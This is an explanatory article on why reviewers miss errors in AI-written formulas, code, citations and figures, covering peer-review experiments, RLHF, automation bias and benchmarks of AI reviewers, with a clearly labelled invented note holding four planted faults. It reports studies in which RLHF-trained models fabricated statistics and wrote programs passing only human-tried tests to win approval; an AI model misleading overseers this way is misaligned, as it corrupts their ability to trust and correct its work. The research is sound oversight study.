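# How reviewers miss errors in plausible-looking formulas, code, citations and figures, and how to catch them

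## How a wrong formula, program, reference or figure can look right

AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues, now write reports, mathematical proofs, software and scientific papers. Most of these documents contain *embedded technical content*, meaning the formulas, code, references, numbers, tables and figures that a reader could check against something outside the prose. When one of these parts is wrong, the sentences around it usually read as well as if it were right, so a reader in a hurry misses the error.

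Made-up references and quotations get past even people who have every reason to be careful. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report that cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The errors became public in October, and the firm agreed to refund part of the fee. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, reports that The New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. AI tools may well make fewer mistakes than they used to, but the remaining ones are harder to spot.

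### Who approves AI output, and what approval does

An *overseer* is the person or AI system whose judgement decides whether an output is used, sent back for correction or rewarded in training. A *reviewer* is anyone who reads an output to find errors. One person often does both, sometimes without noticing. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula and pastes it in has overseen that formula. Editors and journal referees are also overseers, as are the raters AI companies hire to compare answers and the ordinary users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks those companies collect.

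A growing share of this work falls to AI systems, largely because they are cheap. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) estimates that one human comparison of two answers costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI systems also review papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines a leading AI conference where language models wrote 21% of the peer reviews and gave scores one point higher on average.

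When an overseer approves an output that contains an error, the error goes into use. The approval can also become training data and affect what the model writes later.

The second effect comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing raters two answers to the same request, and train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. None of these steps requires anyone to establish that the preferred answer is correct, and often it isn't in any absolute sense, since raters only have to prefer it to the alternative.

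Suppose a rater compares two answers about how many records a trial needs and cannot tell whether either formula is right. One answer is tidy and states no reservations, the other hedges, and the rater picks the tidy one. After many thousands of such choices, the reward model trained on them gives tidy answers high scores, and the language model shifts towards producing them.

How far this goes in practice is partly a matter of argument. *The Polite Liar* (2025), citing earlier work, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, so training ends up rewarding confident assertion. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that raters may also mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow. Lambert writes that optimising too hard against a reward model is known to produce, among other things, long, confident-sounding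 answers that are no more helpful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they found that RLHF raised human approval while barely raising correctness. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that keep supervision accurate when the work is too long or too hard for the overseer to judge unaided.

RLHF is now only one part of training. For problems with a checkable result, developers use what Lambert calls verifiable rewards, where a program tests whether the final answer matches the correct one or the code runs, and the quality of the writing doesn't affect the reward. A report or a literature review has no answer key, so developers increasingly have an AI model grade each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure ancient artefacts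 for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria cover such things as the number of artefacts, the variety of cultures, the sense of mystery and the consistency of the formatting. One criterion mentions accuracy, but none requires the grader to check whether the artefacts exist.

### Why a clean page used to be a fair sign of care

*Surface form* is the fluency, layout, notation, structure and tone of a text, which a reader can judge without checking the content. Judging human work by its surface form was never safe, but it was reasonable, because someone who typesets a derivation has usually gone through it at least once, and someone who types out a reference with volume and page numbers has usually had the article, or another author's citation of it, at hand. A language model can produce an equally clean page just as easily when the content is wrong.

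Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. For those posted since 2023, they scored the complexity of the writing from sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

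These are correlations, and the AI detector used only abstracts. The models of that period were also far weaker than today's, so the reversal may not last. If AI-assisted papers get better, complex prose might stop being associated with bad ones. That probably wouldn't restore the old signal, because complex prose still wouldn't take the effort it once did. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes a similar loss on an online job platform. Before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent employers a stronger signal. Among applicants who used the platform's AI writing tool, more effort was associated with a weaker signal, although the average signal was stronger than before at every level of effort.

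Technical content, like prose, can now look polished even when the work behind it is weak. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done largely by AI agents, uses the term "polished mediocrity" for clean figures and properly formatted references around a hastily conceived study.

Readers may also check work less carefully when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude models from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced a document, a program or something similar. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share who questioned the model's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The differences are small, and Anthropic notes that people may have tested the code or checked the document outside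 the conversations it studied.

### Two ways to misjudge an output

A reviewer's verdict on a piece of work can go wrong in two directions.

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | **False acceptance** |
| **Reviewer flags it** | **False alarm** | Detection |

*False acceptance* means passing something that is wrong, and *false alarm* means flagging something that is right. The rate of one means little without the other, because a reviewer could avoid every false acceptance by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing.

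The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and the *miss rate* is the rest. To measure either, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they often put known errors, called *planted errors*, into a document.

Researchers use "false positive" for both false acceptance (approving wrong work) and false alarm (objecting to correct work). A reader who carries the meaning over from one study to another will mistake one error for the other. Wen and colleagues asked people whether a model's answer was correct, and counted a false positive when someone approved a wrong answer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had AI systems look for planted errors in real papers, and counted a false positive when a system made a baseless complaint about a clean copy. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*,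 avoid the term and write "false success" for accepting a wrong program and "false alarm" for rejecting a correct one.

### A short note with four faults

The following note and everything in it are invented. In this example, an office manager has asked an AI system for a one-page plan to test whether a checking tool reduces errors in the office's records.

> **Trial plan: does the checking tool reduce errors?**
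>
> At present 5% of records contain an error (p₁ = 0.05). We expect the tool to reduce this to 4% (p₂ = 0.04). For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, each group needs
>
> n = 7.849 × p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 3,729 records.
>
> A record counts as an error if its mismatch score is at or above 3. The script applies this rule:
>
> `is_error = mismatch_score > 3`
>
> Harrow and Lindqvist (2019), in "Automated checking and clerical error", found that a similar tool lowered the error rate.
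>
> In a pilot, 20 clerks rated the tool from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. The mean rating was 3.48.

Significance of 5% means that, if the tool makes no difference, the test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that, if the tool cuts errors from 5% to 4%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

The formula lacks a term. Both groups vary by chance, so the numerator should contain p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), and each group then needs about 6,743 records. The error is hard to see because the rest is correct. The constant 7.849 is right for this significance and power, and both p₁ and p₂ appear in the formula, so nothing looks unused. The arithmetic also follows from the formula as printed, so a reader who repeats it gets 3,729 and feels reassured.

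In the code, `> 3` means "above 3", while the text says "at or above 3". The script runs without an error message and handles almost any record one might try correctly, failing only when the score is exactly 3. The sentence before the code makes the mistake harder to notice, because a reader who has just learned what the line is for tends to see that in it. Even real tests miss many errors. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 AI-written patches (small changes to existing programs) that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stricter tests rejected 2,682 of them, though some of the stricter tests demand more than the original task did.

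The paper by Harrow and Lindqvist is invented for this example, but suppose it exists and reports that error rates went up, the opposite of what it is cited for. The reference is complete, the title fits the subject, and the cited finding is what the manager hoped to hear. Someone who looks it up will find a real paper and may well check no further.

Twenty whole numbers cannot average 3.48, because their mean must be a multiple of 0.05. Few people check for this when they read a mean, and 3.48 looks plausible because it is within the scale of 1 to 5 and has the usual two decimals.

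Researchers plant similar errors when they test reviewers. Those used by Zubeldia and colleagues included dropped normalisation factors, citations with the conclusion reversed, and numbers whose second decimal differs between a paper's abstract and its body.

### Three causes, one check

Any of these faults could be an honest mistake of the kind people also make. *Deep Learning for Physicists* records an example from February 2025. When told to solve a small shopping problem without showing any reasoning, ChatGPT priced an orange at $5. When asked for its reasoning as well, it gave the correct price of $6.

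Another cause is that models make things up to fill a gap. Training on text rewards plausible continuations and, as the same lecture notes explain, when the model has no answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. The familiar result is an invented reference, but a model can also fill the gap with an unsupported claim. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight wrong proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, but every proof relied on a claim it did not justify. One introduced a false statement as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and a reader who checked only the references in that proof would have found nothing to object to. The proportions mean little, because the sample was only eight proofs on three questions and the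 model was well below the best of its time.

The remaining cause is training for approval, as in RLHF, which can make wrong output look right without any intention to deceive. If raters reward answers that leave nothing unresolved, training favours such answers, even when an accurate answer would have left something unresolved.

A reviewer usually cannot tell from the page which of these causes produced an error. The missing term in the sample-size formula might be a slip, a half-remembered formula or a habit of giving one clean number. Knowing the cause can help a reviewer decide where to look, since training towards approval should reduce the errors that overseers notice and leave the others. But the check is the same for every cause, because recomputing the sample size gives 6,743 whatever led to 3,729. The advantage of a *mechanical check*, such as running code, recomputing a number or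 looking up a reference, is that its result does not depend on how convincing the text is. For mathematics, the strictest mechanical check is a *proof checker*, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

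## How often human reviewers miss errors

In the 1990s medical journals began planting errors in papers to see how many their referees would report, and the average referee missed most of them.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a paper about a fictitious drug trial, put ten major errors into it and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. 203 of them reviewed it. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

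For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, and according to a later overview, *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Reviewers did no better when the authors' names were hidden or when they had to sign their reports.

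Training did not help reviewers much either. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers of the BMJ, a leading medical journal, to receive a day of teaching, a self-study package or nothing. Each reviewer was to read three papers over the following months, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method, and knew the papers were part of a study. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, which they read before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so some reviewers must have found almost none of the major errors and others half or more.

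These counts may understate what referees notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, once reviewed a BMJ paper without knowing it was a test with eight planted errors. She recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that she named three fatal flaws and offered to list more if the editors wanted them, but heard nothing back. An experimenter counting errors would give her three out of eight, although her verdict on the paper was right.

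Reviewers stopping early once they decide to reject a paper cannot fully explain the missed errors. If it did, the reviewers who rejected a paper should have reported the fewest errors, but in the experiments by Baxt and by Schroter they reported more than the others. Reviewers in the BMJ trial most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance decided which patients got the treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject. Reviewers who want a paper revised have good reason to list what needs fixing, so most of those who didn't mention the problem had probably not seen it.

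### Errors already in print

Flaws in method take some thought to recognise, and reviewers can disagree about how much they matter. Readers also miss more obvious errors, such as two printed numbers that cannot both be true.

For *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of one published heart study. The study contained 39, none of them planted. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for half a percent. Another reported a change of −29.3 for a value that fell from 1,546 to 1,539. The figures also implied that one patient scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4, which no reader noticed. Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none.

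Half of these readers were medical students, so the figure is a poor estimate for professional referees. But the other half did only slightly better, and their median was also zero. The instructions also had little effect. When Cole and colleagues asked readers afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had been comparing the two patient groups or looking for possible conclusions. Only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies.

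Specialists who know what they are looking for do much better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read the same 100 trial reports, usually for less than 40 minutes per report, and a senior scientist reviewed the results. Together they agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 were caught by just one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three, and the senior scientist added the last 33. The average scientist therefore found 46% of the group's total. The true detection rate must be lower if the group missed any discrepancies, which seems likely because so many were found by only one person.

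Peer review also misses errors like these in AI research. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, meaning wrong formulas, derivations, calculations, tables or figures. It flagged an average of 5.9 per paper at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, about five of the flags per 2025 paper would be real mistakes. Most of the mistakes were minor. The expert review did not measure how many mistakes the checker missed, and the rise since 2021 could partly reflect longer papers.

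### Judging AI answers against the clock

A referee reads a paper written for other specialists. People who rate AI answers for a living have less time, and the answers may come from a model trained to please them. Wen and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that RLHF raised approval more than correctness, tested how well people judge answers under those conditions.

In the first of their two tasks, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), far too long to read carefully in that time. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could run it on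 their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more money for a correct judgement than for a wrong one.

The models were small even for 2024. For each task, people judged a model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained two versions, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of that task and the other with one built from general preferences between chatbot answers.

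| Task | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rates before and after are comparable. Tossing a coin would give a rate of 50%. Readers did not do much better than that before RLHF, and they did worse with the task-specific version.

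Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the change.

The kind of error had changed. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer would sometimes contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One reader who accepted a wrong answer said the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full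 set. The model's attempt before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

The programming reward helps explain this. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. This training improves programs on the cases people are likely to try, but not on other cases.

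### The bugs in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that during training on the story questions, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. In most cases that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it had no way to prefer true arguments over false ones.

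A model in that position can do little except guess and produce a persuasive argument for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. They also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. When they kept the new model and truncated the text again, accuracy dropped a good deal, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the truncation matters, and the age of the original model or its lack of written reasoning probably matters too.

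The critique also has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges and corrected only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. This is a milder fault, and they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software outside the richest laboratories, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Many raters do work that way, but the paper had presented the setup as standard practice and had not mentioned either limitation, which readers could not have guessed.

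People approved 30% to 47% of the models' wrong answers before RLHF and 48% to 70% afterwards, and a bug in the training code doesn't change those measurements. The experiment also still shows what happens when a system that lacks the facts is rewarded for sounding right. That can happen outside a laboratory, for example when a model writes a literature review without access to the literature. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that ordinary, competently run RLHF makes models mislead people to this extent. Nobody in this dispute denies that the incentive exists, but the experiment doesn't measure how large it is in a well-built system. Of the two pieces of evidence for the incentive, the programming result is the better one.

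### Too little time

Reviewers may miss errors at these rates for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others. The most obvious is lack of time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, groups of three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answers to the story questions, so someone with time to read the whole story could answer them. But no group judged the same outputs without time pressure, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors three more minutes would have prevented.

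Cole and colleagues found that readers who spent longer noticed more discrepancies, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect). Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The scientists who reached 46% on other trial reports took a median of 23 minutes, only slightly longer than the 20 minutes Cole's readers typically took. The comparison is loose because the reports differed, but it suggests that knowing which sums to redo helps more than spending extra time.

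### Fluency and finish

Readers often take a fluent explanation as a sign that someone has checked it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* reports a 2023 experiment in which people judged factual claims with the help of explanations from the ChatGPT of the time. In their written reasons, many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted a source passage, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read only the retrieved passages were right 54% of the time, and people who read the explanations were right much less often.

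Work that looks finished may discourage checking in a similar way. Anthropic's Fluency Index found that when Claude produced a document or a program, users checked facts slightly less often and were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context. Polish may not be the reason, because some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, may depend less on factual precision.

The same study found that users who went back and forth with Claude to refine a result were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who took the first answer. Questioning an answer is itself a way of continuing the conversation, so some of the difference comes from how the two groups were defined. The figure therefore doesn't establish that iterating makes people more critical.

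### Formulas that impress

Readers who can't follow a formula may take it mainly as a sign of expertise. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed two research abstracts to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. He had added a sentence to one of the abstracts with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in that context. Readers with degrees in the humanities or social sciences tended to rate the research more highly when the equation was included, but readers trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

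Eriksson asked people to judge the quality of the research, not to find errors in it. His result therefore supports only the claim that a formula can raise a non-specialist's opinion of a text without contributing anything to it. A reader who thinks better of the text has less reason to send the formula to a colleague who could check it.

### Trust in the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026) describes an example from a simulation of drone warfare. People classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most of the cases where the robot disagreed.

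People who trust AI more also accept more of its mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used an AI set up to be right 70% of the time, and participants who reported more trust in it accepted more of its answers. The reported correlation is 0.57, but the test statistic printed next to it implies 0.65; the link is strong either way. Scientific American reports a related experiment in which the guidance was right only half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from an AI, those with a favourable attitude to AI did worse, but among people who believed it came from humans, their attitude made no difference.

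*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on marking, which they do every week. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

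When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 1.39 points from the fair mark if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, which is the basis for the headline figure of a 22% larger gap. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the gaps were about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

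The AI label had a real effect, but in only one direction, and it was small compared with the error the teachers left uncorrected under either label. Most of that error would have occurred with a human colleague too. The wrong mark probably pulled the teachers towards it, whoever proposed it, though some may have had their own views on what the work deserved. The teachers also had a checklist that revealed the wrong mark, so the experiment measured only their willingness to overrule it. Real marking, with no checklist, would also test their ability to notice that the mark was wrong.

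Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to how competent the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is shaky because the teachers gave those ratings only after settling on a mark, and the paper reports that they rated the AI as less competent than the human colleague in both situations. The effect also appeared concentrated among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers. Those comparisons are uncertain too, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make safer overseers.

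### What a warning changes

Warning people about AI's mistakes may not be enough to make them check its work. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and has trouble with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. The students who had read the warning about summaries checked the summaries significantly more often. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematics before the study, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

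Puppart and Aru (2025) got a similar result in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Final-year school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of the students first read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce that.

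Warning people about AI errors can make them more alert without making them much better informed about how common the errors are. In one experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. Among those who had noticed errors, the two groups gave similar estimates of how many there were (24.4% and 20.5%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

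Feedback and rewards seem to help more. Researchers at the Wharton business school, also cited by Scientific American, told participants after each item whether they had been right and paid them for correct answers. Both measures reduced participants' deference to faulty AI, though neither eliminated it. Such feedback is rare outside experiments. Someone who pastes in a wrong formula and never hears about it will trust the tool more.

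### Rare errors

People are also worse at finding things that seldom turn up. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target among other objects, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Looking for an object in a picture is different from checking a derivation, so those percentages should not be applied to documents. But if the effect also occurs in documents, most of the experiments on AI errors overstate how well reviewers catch them. Puppart and Aru's students saw a wrong suggestion every other time, and each paper given to the BMJ's referees contained fourteen errors. Someone reviewing a good model's output may read dozens of correct pages before reaching a wrong one.

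Reviewers can miss a larger share of a better model's errors and still let fewer through in total. With Wolfe's numbers, a reviewer would miss 3.5 errors in 100 outputs if 50 were wrong, and 0.3 if only one was. But the 30% miss rate in the second case applies only if the reviewer keeps looking, and they have much less reason to think that reviewing is worth the trouble.

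## How often AI reviewers miss errors planted in papers

AI reviewers don't get bored, so rare errors should cause them less trouble than they cause people, but too much text at once can still make them miss errors. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a collection of 150 papers with 450 planted faults, such as reversed statements and absurd insertions. A language model found 50% of the faults when it read one paper at a time and 2.8% when it received large batches. On the large batches it also reported faults that weren't in any of the papers, including a "quantum-powered toaster". Other benchmarks avoid this problem by giving the reviewer one paper at a time.

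### Thirty papers, 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues built the most detailed of these benchmarks from 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent to be in the tested models' training data. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three faulty copies, each with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, such as a contradiction between two sections. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

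The planted errors were subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error changed a percentage quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a blatant one turned a cited upper limit on cosmic-ray energy into a lower limit. A clear error in a number made one paper report that a 200-fold speed-up had cut a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes, when 13 hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes.

Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. Six were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run with two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other gave nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts. It could also run programs and download papers. Three were publicly available reviewing tools. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues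 built themselves. It has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems, and uses models from three companies.

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that four of the twelve found.

| Reviewer | Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
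| | Machine learning | 28.9 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | Astrophysics | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| | Machine learning | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | Astrophysics | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| | Machine learning | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
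| | Machine learning | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |

Each figure for a single error type is based on about 45 errors, so a gap of a few points means little, but the weakness on citations is much too large to be chance. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found four out of five wrong numbers and only about one in five wrong citations. The two lowest-scoring models, both small and trained specifically for reviewing, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

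Reviewers generally found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but among the general errors they did worst on the clear ones. In machine learning, the better reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were easy to see, such as typos and repeated words. The clear ones included references to evidence that the paper never presents, such as "preliminary checks" with no results. An overall detection rate can therefore be misleadingly high if many of the errors are cosmetic.

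### Prompts, tools and compulsory checks

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap between the best and worst models was about 50 percentage points in both astrophysics and machine learning. The gap is partly due to what the models write by default, since a referee report doesn't have to list every wrong digit and the prompt didn't ask for that. With the detailed prompt, Gemini's detection rate rose to 37.3% in astrophysics and 51.1% in machine learning, and Claude's rose to 53.3% and 72.2%.

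Zubeldia and colleagues got most of that gain with a 471-word prompt that names the four kinds of error and gives a brief example of each. In machine learning, it raised the share of planted errors Gemini caught from 11.1% to 48.9%. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught more with it (68.9%) than with the 6,000-word prompt (61.3%). But the short prompt led to more false alarms in astrophysics, where 17% to 27% of the three models' complaints about clean papers were false, compared with 3% to 6% with the long prompt. In machine learning, the false alarm rate was about equally bad with both prompts.

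The prompt mattered even more for Claude Code. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper without writing any code and found fewer errors than the same model did without tools. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts over the astrophysics papers. Its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. The scripts probably account for only part of this gain, because Claude Opus 4.7 also improved a good deal with the detailed prompt and no tools. Adding tools to the detailed prompt raised detection in astrophysics by 12 points for errors in numbers and 16 for errors in mathematics. Tools made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers have fewer equations.

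Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical has to, because its citation module picks out the paper's most important claims that rest on a reference, fetches the cited papers and has a model compare each claim with its source. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the wrong citations, while none of the other eleven reviewers found more than 26.7%. It missed the rest mainly because the module checks at most 13 claims per paper and often didn't pick the faulty one.

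This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Claude Code and two of the models without any tools found 58% to 60% of the wrong citations and Skepthical found 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest two reasons. By their count, someone who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors (such as a famous method credited to the wrong authors) without opening the cited paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to recall the machine-learning literature better, since they did better even on errors that should require the source. The two sets may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the field, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones.

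Compulsory retrieval therefore looks most useful where the model lacks built-in knowledge of the literature, which is also where a human reviewer is most likely to want help. The case for Skepthical as a whole is weaker. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt came within two points of it in both fields. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and took about 24 minutes, while single models with the long prompt averaged about 55 cents and two minutes. Its computer algebra also contributed little to finding mathematical errors. Of the 31 that Skepthical found in astrophysics, only 7 appeared in the mathematics module's own report, and most of the rest came from models reading the paper.

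### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by working out what share of each reviewer's complaints about the clean copies were clearly false. The share was below 10% for most reviewers but varied greatly with the kind of complaint. Across the stronger reviewers, about 3% of general complaints were false, compared with 30% of mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false alarms.

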